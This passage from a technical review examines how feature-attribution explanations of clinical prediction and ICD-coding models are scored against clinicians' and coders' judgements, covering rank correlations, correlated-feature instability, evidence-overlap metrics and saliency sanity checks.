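If the squared rank differences for six features add up to 6, rho is 1 − 36/210 ≈ 0.83. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Kendall's tau compares the features in pairs. If C pairs have the same order in both rankings and D pairs have opposite orders, then

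$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Six features form 15 pairs, and the two rankings order three of them differently: lactate and breathing rate, blood pressure and age, and temperature and sodium. Tau is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. A tau of 0.60 in one paper can therefore represent the same level of agreement as a rho of 0.83 in another.

Top-k overlap is the share of the top k features that two rankings have in common. The clinicians' top three are lactate, breathing rate and blood pressure, and the model's are breathing rate, lactate and age, so the overlap is two of three. This is weak evidence of agreement, because two random rankings of six features share at least two of their top three half the time. On average, the top k of two random rankings of n features have k²/n features in common, which is 1.5 here.

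All three measures ignore the size of the attributions. Scores of 0.30 and 0.29 produce the same two ranks as scores of 0.30 and 0.01, although retraining the model could easily reverse the order of the close pair. Evaluators also usually drop the sign before ranking, so a model that lowers its predicted risk when lactate rises could match clinicians who rank lactate first because a rise signals higher risk.

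Rho and tau give the bottom of the list as much weight as the top, so swapping temperature and sodium near the bottom lowers the score as much as swapping lactate and breathing rate near the top. Top-k overlap ignores the order within the top k and everything below it. If k is 3, the score is the same whether the explanation ranks a critical feature 4th or 40th.

When clinicians rate features on a five-point scale instead of ranking them, many features tie. To compute rho, the evaluator gives tied features the average of the ranks they occupy, then calculates the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks, because the short formula for rho doesn't hold when there are ties. Tau-b adjusts tau for ties. Top-k overlap has no such adjustment, so if five features tie for tenth place, the evaluator has to decide which ones belong in the top ten.

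A high correlation between short lists is also weak evidence of agreement. Six features have 720 possible orders, of which 21 give a rho of at least 0.83 and another 21 give −0.83 or lower. The two-sided p-value is therefore 42/720 ≈ 0.058, so even the close match in the example is not significant at the 5% level. To be significant, rho must reach about 0.89 with six features, 0.58 with 12 and 0.47 with 18.

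Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, compared the SHAP ranking of 18 features in a model that predicts death after a brain haemorrhage with rankings from a language model, not from clinicians. Four ways of prompting the language model gave rho values between 0.32 and 0.47. Only the highest was significant (p = 0.049), and one narrowly significant result in four attempts could easily be chance.

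A significant rho shows only that the explanation's ranking matches the clinicians' ranking better than a random order would. A stronger baseline ranks the features by how well each one predicts the outcome on its own, without using the model. If this baseline matches the clinicians' ranking equally well, the explanation's agreement with clinicians may show only that their views fit the data.

### Why a faithful ranking can differ from a clinician's

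When measurements rise and fall together, importance can be split between them or shift from one to another. For example, a hypothetical model computes a weighted sum of lactate, systolic blood pressure and mean blood pressure, each expressed as standard deviations from normal in the dangerous direction. The two pressures are so closely related that the model can use either. Three training runs might produce the weights below, which in this model are proportional to the average size of the attributions. The last column compares each ranking with a clinician's, which puts systolic pressure first, lactate second and mean pressure third.

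| Training run | Lactate | Systolic pressure | Mean pressure | Both pressures | Rho with clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 |

The three models make almost identical predictions, and each ranking correctly describes its model, yet rho ranges from perfect agreement to complete reversal. If the evaluator treats the two pressures as one feature, all three models rank blood pressure above lactate, as the clinician would.

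Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this problem has no complete solution. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it puts every feature in order. In the table, a faithful ranking must place systolic pressure above mean pressure for run B and below it for run C, so the ranking cannot be stable. The researchers also checked the proof by computer.

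SHAP can rank correlated features differently when a model is retrained with a different random seed. In one test, researchers trained 50 models with different seeds on a public breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Two of the features, the "worst perimeter" and "worst area" of the cells, have a correlation of 0.98, and their ranks swapped in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2% of comparisons because one feature was clearly more important. Some of the instability came from using different test patients for each model, and fixing the test set reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

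Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the total score for a group of correlated features and treating the order within the group as arbitrary. For SHAP, the evaluator should add the group's signed scores for each patient, then average the absolute values of these totals across patients. Clinicians should then rank the same groups. *Development of an interpretable machine-learning model to predict insufficient functional improvement*, a study of stroke rehabilitation, similarly interprets SHAP by type of predictor.

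Caraker and colleagues' other remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 retrained models. This gives a steadier ranking, although averages of 25 models still reversed the order of perimeter and area in about 30% of comparisons. The average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce rather than the one model a hospital uses.

How often doctors order a test also affects its rank. A model can use blood pressure for almost every patient, but a more specific test may exist only for patients doctors already suspected of having the disease. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, give an extreme case. They merged clinical records with a much larger telephone survey that had no blood tests, so HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar used to diagnose diabetes, was missing for about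 72% of the people in the training data. They filled the gaps with the median.

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among patients and measures how much worse the model performs. In one model, HbA1c scored close to zero. Most patients hadn't had the test, and their missing results had been filled in with the median, so shuffling mostly swapped identical values. Any clinician would rank HbA1c near the top. The low score fairly reflects how little this model's overall performance depends on the test, but it doesn't measure the test's value for patients who have had it.

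Averaging over all patients can also understate the importance of a feature that few of them have. Suppose an immune disorder affects 1% of children and adds 0.50 to a model's risk score. In a simple additive model, the disorder's SHAP value is 0.495 for each affected child and −0.005 for every other child, so its average absolute value is about 0.01. If age typically shifts the score by 0.05, it ranks far above the disorder, even though the disorder matters about ten times as much for a child who has it. Clinicians who rate the disorder as very important are probably thinking of the affected children. An evaluator can make the two rankings more comparable by averaging only over patients who have the feature, or by asking clinicians about individual patients.

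Clinicians may also rank features by causal importance or urgency, while a model ranks them by how much they help it predict. *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes* (Rongali, Rose and colleagues, 2020) reports that its model gave high risk scores to patients prescribed a scopolamine patch. Doctors prescribe the patch to dying patients to reduce secretions in the airway. The patch predicts death very well but does not cause it, so a physician who ranks causes would put it near the bottom.

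*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) studied explanations of models that predicted whether an adult in hospital would trigger an alert within eight hours. The hospital's system recorded which measurement set off each alert. For a model built from decision trees, the feature that SHAP ranked first matched the recorded trigger in only 48% of correct predictions. SHAP often ranked length of stay first, which does not trigger alerts. After the researchers excluded those predictions, the match rate rose to between 75% and 80%.

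A recorded trigger is less subjective than a clinician's ranking. But matching it is easier than it sounds, because the model's inputs include most of the measurements that define an alert. Sepsis definitions built from a model's own inputs have the same problem.

### Studies that compared models with clinicians

In *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used 8,464 hospital admissions to predict which children would need intensive care within 24 hours. Their best model, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.99. Three paediatricians rated the features on a five-point scale. The researchers ranked the features by average rating and compared this ranking with the model's SHAP ranking.

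The model's top ten features and the clinicians' top ten had three in common: cardiovascular disease, neuropsychological disease and the lowest systolic blood pressure. Liu and colleagues saw this as support for the model's explainability, but they did not report a rank correlation, and chance would produce about the same overlap. The model used up to 41 features. If both rankings covered all 41, two random top tens would share 2.4 features on average, and three or more in 46% of cases.

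The disagreements are more informative. The paediatricians rated immunodeficiency the most important feature, but it had very little importance in the model. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors treat immunodeficient children early, which keeps some of them out of intensive care. Immunodeficiency may also be too rare to have a high average score. The model could not rank some tests that doctors might value, including blood gases and procalcitonin (a marker of bacterial infection), because the researchers dropped features with more than 30% of values missing.

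Temperature shows why the direction of a feature's effect matters. The model ranked peak temperature second, and children who went to intensive care had a lower median peak (37.6 °C) than those who did not (38.4 °C). A paediatrician who rated temperature as important might well have been thinking of high fever, but the two would still appear to agree when only their rankings were compared.

Rongali and colleagues had too many features for physicians to rate them all, so they sampled 30. Their model predicted death from the diagnoses, drugs and abnormal test results of 7,537 patients. To measure a feature's importance, they removed it from a patient's record and noted how far the predicted risk fell. They ranked the features for one randomly chosen patient and drew four at random from each of three groups: the top 20, those ranked from 20 to 50, and the rest. They drew another 18 in a similar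 way from a ranking for the whole population. Five physicians who did not know the model's ranking rated the 30 features in random order for clinical relevance.

Asking physicians to rate features from both the top and bottom of the list is better than asking them to review only the top. If every physician rates a feature from the bottom group highly, that reveals an omission that a review of the top features would miss. The physicians also cannot assume that everything on the list is supposed to be relevant. Finally, calculating a meaningful correlation requires features that differ in importance, and the differences among the top 20 may be too small for anyone to rank reliably.

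The design could still miss an important feature ranked near the bottom, since four features drawn from the hundreds or thousands there are unlikely to include it. An evaluator can reduce this risk by asking clinicians to name the features they consider important before they see any list. When a model has only a few dozen features, as in the pneumonia study, clinicians can rate all of them.

For the 12 features from the single patient, the model's scores had an average correlation of 0.58 with the physicians' ratings, compared with 0.71 between physicians. Rongali and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which reflects the size of scores as well as their order. They considered the model's ranking valid partly because 0.58 was not significantly lower than 0.71, but a test with so few features and physicians could easily miss a real difference. A logistic regression, a much simpler model,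 reached 0.52. This comparison may have favoured the more complex model, because the researchers chose the features to span its ranking rather than the regression's.

One physician disagreed with the others about several features. Leaving out this physician raises the model's average correlation with the physicians from 0.58 to 0.68, but it also raises the average correlation between physicians from about 0.70 to 0.78. The model's score of 0.68 should therefore be compared with 0.78.

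The correlations were negative for the features drawn from the population ranking: −0.19 for diagnoses, −0.43 for drugs and −0.37 for test results. Rongali and colleagues explain that many serious conditions are rare, so they contribute little to an average over all patients. That is plausible, but if the 18 features were divided evenly among the three types, each correlation is based on six features and could easily be due to chance.

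Some recent papers still use the weaker design. In *SIM-Shapley* (2025), an emergency physician reviewed only the top-ranked features of a model that predicts death in hospital and found them plausible. In *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (2026), an expert reviewed the 20 features that most increased the predicted probability of APDS, an inherited immune disorder, and judged 18 to be consistent with it. Interpreting that result requires knowing how the expert would have judged the other features. If the expert would have accepted 90% of all the features in the data, a random selection of 20 would also contain 18 acceptable features on average. The paper adds that clinical context can plausibly explain the two exceptions, tetanus and a rattling sound in the lungs, but almost any ranking would pass a review that accepts such explanations after the fact.

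In *Temporal Fusion Nexus*, Kumar, Rauch and colleagues (2026) compared complete lists of features. They used data from 3,382 kidney transplants in Berlin to develop a model that predicts outcomes after a transplant from 26 features and clinical notes. A clinician with more than 20 years' experience independently rated each feature's relevance to three outcomes on a five-point scale. Rho between the SHAP ranking and the clinician's ratings was 0.62 for loss of the transplanted kidney, 0.54 for rejection and 0.42 for death.

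For kidney loss, the SHAP ranking put creatinine and eGFR first. Both measure kidney function, and the clinician also considered them relevant. Sex and blood group were low on both lists. The main disagreement was over white blood cell count. Features that are obviously relevant or irrelevant can produce much of a correlation like this, so recomputing rho for only the features in the middle would be a useful check.

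The lower agreement for death may be due to chance. With 26 features, a rho of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, and a rho of 0.42 has one of roughly 0 to 0.7. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agreement was lower because death has many causes and their data mostly concern the kidney. They acknowledge that relying on one clinician is a limitation. The study therefore can't show how closely clinicians agree with each other, and any unreliability in that one person's ratings limits how high the correlation can be. The ranking also leaves out the content of the clinical notes, which improved the predictions, but the researchers could not trace the improvement to particular words or concepts.

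### Disagreement between explanation methods

Each of these studies used one explanation method, and another method might have ranked the same model's features differently. Kishore and Navaneethan ranked 12 features of their diabetes model with SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. High blood pressure came first with SHAP, eighth with LIME and last with permutation importance. A clinician who ranked it first would appear to agree with the model if the study used SHAP, and to disagree completely if it used permutation importance.

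The two researchers think that SHAP's score for high blood pressure includes its effect in combination with high cholesterol and related conditions. Permutation importance gives it a low score because the model can still recover most of the information from correlated features after the blood pressure values are shuffled. LIME's linear model misses effects that depend on combinations of features.

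Rho was −0.46 between SHAP and permutation importance, 0.24 between SHAP and LIME, and 0.15 between permutation importance and LIME. With 12 features, none of these differs significantly from zero. The paper also gives a different maximum correlation in its introduction, and two of its p-values don't match the correlations beside them. The ranks of individual features are therefore better evidence than the summary statistics.

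Methods based on the same theory can also disagree. *φ-Table* (2025) applied six ranking methods based on Shapley values to a single neural network and found that the top five features could differ noticeably. The term "Shapley values" alone therefore does not fully specify a paper's method.

Agreement is sometimes much better. *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning* reports the same six top predictors of thyroid cancer for a logistic regression and two tree-based models. For the logistic regression alone, the SHAP ranking and the ranking by standardised coefficients had a rho of 0.85. This is high, but both rankings describe one simple model whose formula is known exactly. The rankings may differ partly because SHAP's average absolute score gives less weight to a rare yes-or-no feature than a standardised coefficient does.

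The top feature may also be more stable than the rest of the list. Brankovic and colleagues compared three combinations of model and explanation method for individual patients. All three agreed on the most important feature in 84% of cases, on the top two in 20% and on the top three in less than 3%. These figures reflect differences between the two models as well as between explanation methods. The 84% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, because an administrative feature such as length of stay ranked first in 37% of cases for one combination and under 3% for another.

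As with heat maps, a result from a single explanation method applies to that method and model together, so a low rho might be higher with another method. Evaluators should choose the method before seeing the clinicians' rankings and also report results from the other methods.

The choice of feature-ranking method should depend on the question the clinicians answered. If they ranked the features that most affect a patient's risk, a method that divides the model's output among its features, such as SHAP, is the closer match. If they ranked the tests that the hospital most needs to keep, permutation importance is closer, provided that the evaluator shuffles correlated tests together. Averaging the methods' rankings would not settle the disagreement, because the average would not correspond to either question.

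### Features with a clear meaning

In *Semantic match*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) argue that attributions are easier to use for tables than for images. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a person looking at a heat map has to guess which pattern in the highlighted area the model responded to. They borrow an example in which heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight nearly the same parts of a photo of a dog. The husky map looks sensible only because the viewer assumes the model recognised a snout.

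In tabular data, a high score for systolic blood pressure refers only to systolic blood pressure. Cinà and colleagues call this a semantic match, meaning that the explanation has a defined meaning and translates unambiguously into a concept the user already has. A clinician can then question the explanation, for example by pointing out that the patient's pressure is low because of a drug the doctors can adjust.

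One proposal for images, presented as a concept rather than a finished test, is to check the viewer's interpretation in two directions. If a heat map seems to show that the model responded to an animal's tail, images with similar explanations should all have highlighted tails, and images with tails should all produce similar explanations.

The argument supports comparing feature rankings with clinicians' rankings, because both rankings at least cover the same features. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the feature ranking accurately describes the model. They also note that the advantage disappears when the meaning lies in a combination of features, such as a pattern of creatinine and eGFR that indicates a stage of kidney damage. In a time series, the trend may be unclear even when each value is clear. Users also need training to interpret the features correctly.

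Even a single feature can be ambiguous. Doctors order some tests only when they are worried, so the existence of a result can be informative whatever its value. The kidney transplant model tracks which values are missing for this reason. In such a model, a high attribution for the white blood cell count might reflect the count, the decision to measure it, or both, whereas the clinician's rating probably concerns the count. In the hospital alert study, the number of vital signs recorded was among the top features, and it partly reflects how closely staff were already watching the patient. Where possible, developers should give the model the test result and whether someone ordered the test as separate features, so that clinicians can rate each one.

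## Scoring highlighted text against marked evidence

A clinical note often states the same fact several times in different ways. If a model highlights one mention and an expert marks another, the evaluator has to decide whether they agree. This problem arises in automatic medical coding. Hospitals translate each patient's notes into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), such as I10 for ordinary high blood pressure, mainly for billing and statistics. A model can suggest the codes, but it must also point to the words that support each one so that a person can check the suggestion without rereading the whole record.

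### Evidence from professional coders

The experts in this task are usually professional coders, not the doctors who treated the patient. A coder looks for text that justifies a code under the billing rules and does not reconsider the diagnosis. If a doctor wrote "hypertension", the coder marks that word, whatever the blood pressure readings were. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) explain in *MDACE* that coders should not take codes from nursing notes, and should take procedure codes only from a note about the procedure. High agreement with coders therefore shows that a model highlights text a billing department would accept. Users of a coding system need this, but the agreement is weak evidence that the model relies on the signs a doctor would use to make the diagnosis.

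MDACE is a public dataset of records from 302 intensive care admissions in which coders marked the evidence for each code. Two coders who specialise in hospital bills marked "sufficient" evidence, meaning enough text to justify each code, in all the admissions. Two others, who specialise in doctors' fees, marked "complete" evidence, meaning every supporting passage, in 52 of them. The first pair marked about 1.2 passages per code and the second about 3.4. The passages average about two words.

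Before the main work, the two coders in each team independently marked the same three admissions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for sufficient evidence and 0.24 for complete evidence. Coders had often marked the same or similar evidence in different places, and one of the coders for doctors' fees lacked experience. After the coders reviewed their disagreements and a supervisor settled the rest, alpha rose to 0.97 for sufficient evidence and 0.96 for complete evidence. Coders can therefore settle on a common answer, but the later figures are not a human benchmark because the coders were no longer working independently.

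### Precision, recall and F1 for text

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let M be the tokens that the model's attribution marks for a code, after a threshold, and C the tokens that the coder marked. As with heat maps, precision is |M ∩ C| / |M| and recall is |M ∩ C| / |C|. Their harmonic mean, F1, has the same formula as the Dice coefficient:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|M \cap C|}{|M| + |C|}$$

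In an invented note, the first line reads "History: HTN, gout" and the second reads "Continue lisinopril for hypertension". HTN is a common abbreviation for hypertension. For the code I10, the model marks "HTN" and the coder marks "hypertension". Counting each word as one token, M and C contain one token each and have none in common, so F1 is 0 / 2 = 0. Both answers are right, but the model gets the same score as it would for marking "gout".

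If the model had instead highlighted "lisinopril for hypertension", its recall would be 1, its precision 1/3 and its F1 0.50. Lisinopril is a blood pressure drug, so the extra words are at least related to the code.

Some studies also report position-independent scores, which compare the wording regardless of where it appears. If the model and the coder mark the same word in different lines, it counts as a match, but "HTN" and "hypertension" still count as different.

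### When two teams mark different evidence

Sufficient evidence should be part of the complete evidence. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) checked this in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, using the notes that both MDACE teams had coded. In 331 cases, both teams had assigned the same code to the same note, but the sufficient evidence was a subset of the complete evidence in only 55 of them (17%).

The true overlap may be somewhat higher. Beckh and colleagues counted strict subsets, which may leave out codes for which both teams marked exactly the same words. The test also fails if one team marked "severe hypertension" and the other marked only "hypertension". Still, a figure this low makes it unwise to assume that the "complete" evidence contains everything a competent coder would accept.

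A score can depend heavily on which team marked the evidence. Suppose a note mentions hypertension four times, one token each. One team marks only the first mention, and the other marks all four.

| Model marks | F1 against sufficient evidence | F1 against complete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All four mentions | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Only the first mention | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Only the last mention | 0 | 0.40 |

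The choice of team reverses the ranking of the first two models, although neither marked anything wrong. Real models often behave like the first one. Beckh and colleagues found that models tend to mark more text than the coders did, and sometimes mark "hypertension" in four different places. This repetition lowers precision when the models are scored against sufficient evidence.

In this example, switching to the complete evidence at least removes the penalty for correct extra mentions. It wouldn't reliably do so in MDACE, because for most of the 331 codes, each team may have marked text that the other left out. It would be fairer to have coders mark every mention and group the interchangeable ones. A model would then get full credit for marking any mention in a group and no penalty for marking the others.

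### Graded matches

Beckh and colleagues argue that a highlight is often useful if it brings the coder to the right part of the note. They therefore sort each explanation into one of five types:

- Empty: no token scores above the threshold.
- Exact match: the model and the coder marked the same tokens.
- Proximate match: the model marked at least one token in every passage the coder marked, and any extra tokens lie within 10 tokens of the coder's evidence.
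- Partial match: there is some overlap, but the model missed a passage entirely or marked something further away.
- No match: the two have no tokens in common.

They applied this scheme to 586 cases from 61 discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. One coding model was trained on marked evidence as well as codes, and the other on codes alone. The first did better, with at least one correct token in about 80% of cases. Exact matches were much less common, and both models achieved one in only 49 cases (8%).

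Two of the researchers then read the pairs with no overlap and judged whether the model's words meant the same as the coder's. The meanings matched in 46% of these cases for the first model and 53% for the second. If those judgements are right, the first model found suitable words in nearly 90% of all cases. However, the two researchers had only basic medical knowledge, and they saw the marked words without the surrounding text, so they would have accepted "hypertension" even if the note said that the patient's mother had it.

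The 80% is also generous, because a model that highlighted the whole note would include a correct token in every case. Beckh and colleagues chose the two models by their explanation scores from ten training runs of each type, so an average run would probably do worse.

Some mismatches depend on what counts as evidence. A model highlighted "ACE", part of the name of a class of blood pressure drugs, for hypertension, and the antiviral drug acyclovir for shingles. Beckh and colleagues point out that doctors prescribe drugs for more than one condition, and that a drug given after the diagnosis does not explain it. A drug name could be a shortcut or reasonable supporting evidence. Coders need to be told before they start whether drug names count, or the score will depend on their habits.

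Capital letters led the software to split "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" (too much bilirubin in the blood) into nine tokens, and neither model found the relevant ones. When an evaluator pools tokens across codes, a word like this counts nine times as much as a word kept as one token. Scoring whole words would avoid this problem and produce highlights people can read.

The most serious gap is that explanations for wrong suggestions get no score because, as with false alarms on X-rays, nobody has marked evidence for them. The 586 cases contain only codes that the coders assigned, including over 200 that each model failed to predict. In practice, a reviewer sees explanations only for the codes the model suggested, right or wrong. Beckh and colleagues ask researchers to report at least the number of wrong suggestions. It would be more informative to show coders a sample of these suggestions and record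 how often the highlighted text leads them to accept a wrong code.

### Combining attention with gradients

The two models came from an earlier study, *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024). The study aimed to produce explanations as good as those of a model trained on marked evidence, without paying coders to mark training data. Most earlier work on medical coding had used attention weights as the explanation, but Edin and colleagues noticed that these weights were often high for punctuation and formatting symbols. Such tokens made up 32.2% of the test notes but only 5.8% of the evidence coders had marked.

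They suspect that the network stores information about nearby words at these positions. The last layer then reads it from there, so a comma can receive a high weight although the comma itself tells the model nothing. Gradient-based scores rarely had this problem, and they made different mistakes. Edin and colleagues therefore multiplied the two in a method called AttInGrad:

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \left\lVert x_i \odot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

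Here x_i is the vector (list of numbers) that represents token i, F is the model's output for the code, and a_i is the attention weight that the code gives to the token. ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and the double bars give the length of the resulting vector. A token needs both a high attention weight and a high gradient part to rank highly. For example, a comma with an attention weight of 0.5 and a gradient part of 0.1 scores 0.05, while a word with 0.3 and 0.6 scores 0.18.

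Part of AttInGrad's advantage over plain attention comes from removing punctuation. When the researchers set the scores of all punctuation tokens to zero, the F1 of plain attention rose from 36.5% to 40.2%. AttInGrad scored slightly higher with the same filter, at 42.4%.

Edin and colleagues also tried three ways of making the model less sensitive to irrelevant words. One penalised large gradients during training, another added small disturbances chosen to cause errors, and the third (token masking) trained the model to give the same answers with about 90% of its input hidden. All three had small effects on agreement, far smaller than the effect of the choice of explanation method. For gradient × input, F1 rose from 31.6% to 33.0% with the gradient penalty and 33.1% with token masking, but fell to 31.4% with the added disturbances. For AttInGrad, token masking raised F1 from 41.5% to 41.9%,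 and the other two lowered it. Accuracy at predicting codes hardly changed.

The table compares F1 with two measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the relative fall in the model's output when the evaluator hides the highest-ranked tokens, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the evaluator hides everything except the highest-ranked tokens, so a lower value is better. Both are averages over different numbers of highest-ranked tokens, up to 100. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

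| Training | Explanation method | F1 (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only | Random scores | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Codes only | Attention | 36.6 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Codes only | Gradient × input | 31.6 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Codes only | AttInGrad | 41.5 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Codes only, with token masking | AttInGrad | 41.9 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Codes and marked evidence | Attention | 42.2 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
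| Codes and marked evidence | Gradient × input | 32.0 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Codes and marked evidence | AttInGrad | 43.0 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

Training on marked evidence raised the F1 of attention from 36.6% to 42.2%, but it barely affected gradient × input. If the model had learned to rely on better words, both methods should have improved. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mainly corrected the attention weights, because it directly rewarded the model for placing them on the marked words. The 181 notes with marked evidence may also have been too few to change which words the model relies on.

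With AttInGrad, models trained without marked evidence scored within about two percentage points of those trained with it. This difference is small, since F1 varied by two to five points between training runs. However, Beckh and colleagues note that the researchers chose the threshold for every model using evidence that coders had marked in a separate set of notes. A hospital with no marked evidence would have to set the threshold some other way, and might get worse results.

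On the faithfulness measures, AttInGrad beat attention for every type of training. Gradient × input had better sufficiency but worse comprehensiveness, so neither method was clearly more faithful. Comparing models is riskier because they can react differently to hidden text. Attention in the models trained on marked evidence had a much worse sufficiency (0.42) than AttInGrad with token masking (0.18), but this gap may not reflect a difference in faithfulness. Edin and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using a similar measure to compare models, and the same objection applies here.

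Explanations matched the coders' evidence better for codes that the model predicted correctly than for codes it missed. For AttInGrad with ordinary training, F1 was 43.9% for correct predictions and 35.7% for missed codes. An average over both therefore understates the agreement for correct predictions, and neither figure includes codes that the model suggested wrongly.

Computing time limits the choice of methods for long notes. LIME and a version of SHAP took about 45 minutes on a powerful processor to explain one example, so Edin and colleagues tried them on only one trained model. On that model, LIME's F1 was 36.1% and AttInGrad's was 39.9%.

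The random baseline of 0.4% is easy to beat because most words in a note are unrelated to any given code. A better baseline would search the note for the words in the code's official description. Beckh and colleagues found that these descriptions share almost no words with the coders' evidence for most codes, but match it closely for some, such as snoring. For codes like snoring, high agreement may show only that the model finds words a simple search would also find.

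### Evidence from language models

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) compares three sources of evidence. The first is entity linking, which connects a phrase such as "T2DM" to a standard medical term, here type 2 diabetes. The second is a language model that is given a note and one of its codes and must copy out the passages that support the code. The third is the attention weights of three coding models.

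Li and colleagues built a new reference dataset because they consider MDACE a poor match for models trained on the hospital's original codes. The MDACE coders had coded each admission from scratch, and on average their codes overlapped with the original ones by 37%. The new dataset keeps the original codes for 150 discharge summaries, and an annotator marked the words, phrases and sentences that support them, including drugs and other indirect evidence. The marked passages average 5.4 tokens, compared with 2.1 in MDACE.

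The annotator had a medical degree but was not a professional coder. A second annotator, also with a medical degree, marked evidence for some of the codes in 13 of the summaries. Their agreement, measured by average F1, was 53% for tokens and 32% for whole passages. The second annotator marked about 80% of the tokens that the first had marked, but the first had marked only 44% of the tokens that the second did, so the reference probably still omits a good deal of valid evidence, though it is richer than MDACE.

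The table shows F1 in per cent against the first annotator's evidence. For the coding models, it gives the range of the three.

| Source of evidence | Whole passages | Tokens | Tokens, ignoring position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity linking | 10.3 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2-Flash | 21.6 | 30.1 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.6 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| Coding models' attention | 0.1–0.7 | 3.1–5.0 | 6.5–8.8 |

The language models did best by a wide margin, and newer ones would probably do better. But Gemini was given the correct code and only had to find text that supported it. The passages it found do not show why any of the coding models chose a code. They would not show Gemini's reasons either if it had chosen the code itself, because a language model's account of its own reasons needs separate testing. The passages can help a coder find the relevant text, whichever system suggested the code.

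Li and colleagues conclude from the low scores for attention that the coding models' evidence does not align with human explanations, but their cut-off may explain much of this result. They selected the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights, whereas the annotator marked only about 13 tokens per code on average. If they selected 200 tokens for each code, since the models weight tokens separately for each code, even a model that found all 13 would have an F1 of only about 12%. In Edin and colleagues' study, attention reached 36.6% with a threshold tuned on a separate set of notes, although that study used different notes from Li and colleagues' and shorter evidence.

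The faithfulness test also suggests that attention finds words the models rely on. Li and colleagues kept only the 200 highest-ranked tokens, 11% to 16% of the text, and reran the coding models. For the best of the three models, precision fell by 10% on the 50 most common codes and by 25% on the full set of codes. They did not run this test on the language models' evidence.

### Training on generated evidence

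Li and colleagues then had Gemini mark evidence in thousands of notes and used the marked notes to train other models. In one approach, they rewarded a coding model for placing its attention on the words Gemini had marked. The model's token F1 rose only from 9.5% to 10.6%, and its accuracy at predicting codes stayed about the same.

The other approach trained a model to label each word in the note with the code it supports, if any. The model assigns a code to the patient when it labels a passage with that code. Its F1 for whole passages was 26.5%, compared with 4.1% for the attention of an ordinary coding model and 18.2% for Gemini on the same notes. Li and colleagues think it beat Gemini because it learned the pattern from many notes and applied it consistently, whereas Gemini sometimes overlooked a mention. But Gemini had a higher F1 for tokens, 29.4% compared with 21.8%.

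This design ties the evidence closely to the prediction, because the model assigns no code without a passage. It doesn't show which surrounding words led the model to label that passage. The model was also less accurate than the ordinary coding model, with an F1 for codes of 53.5% against 61.1% when every code counts equally. A hospital would have to decide whether easier checking justifies the additional mistakes.

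Showing Gemini evidence that the annotator had marked in five other notes greatly increased its agreement with the annotator. For hypertension, token F1 rose from 27.0% to 53.8%. The examples may have taught Gemini to recognise better evidence, or only to copy the annotator's habits, such as how many words to include. Because the same annotator supplied both the examples and the reference labels, the test can't distinguish between these explanations, and the labels are no longer an independent check on Gemini's output.

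The examples for long-term use of anticoagulants suggest that a model can copy mistakes from the examples it is given. They list aspirin and clopidogrel, which prevent clots in a different way from anticoagulants and have their own codes in the American version of ICD-10. A professional coder would probably have rejected them as evidence for this code. Gemini's token F1 for the code rose from 35.8% to 45.8% after it saw the examples, but the test covered only 17 notes. Scoring Gemini against a professional coder's independent marks on those notes would show how much of the gain remains.

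## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

As the worked example showed, agreement with clinicians is much better evidence of faithfulness when the explanation method has also passed controls. It makes sense to run the easiest controls first. Randomizing a network's weights and altering its inputs require only the finished model. Planting a feature means training another model, and synthetic data requires software that can generate realistic images.

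### Randomizing the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. In the first, the evaluator replaces a network's learned weights with random values, one layer at a time from the output towards the input, and recomputes the heat map at each step. In the second, the evaluator shuffles the labels among the training images, trains a new network until it has memorised the wrong labels, and compares its heat maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. If the explanation of a CT scan stays the same after a network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it does not explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

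The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while passing the gradient back through the network. Its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomized the weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

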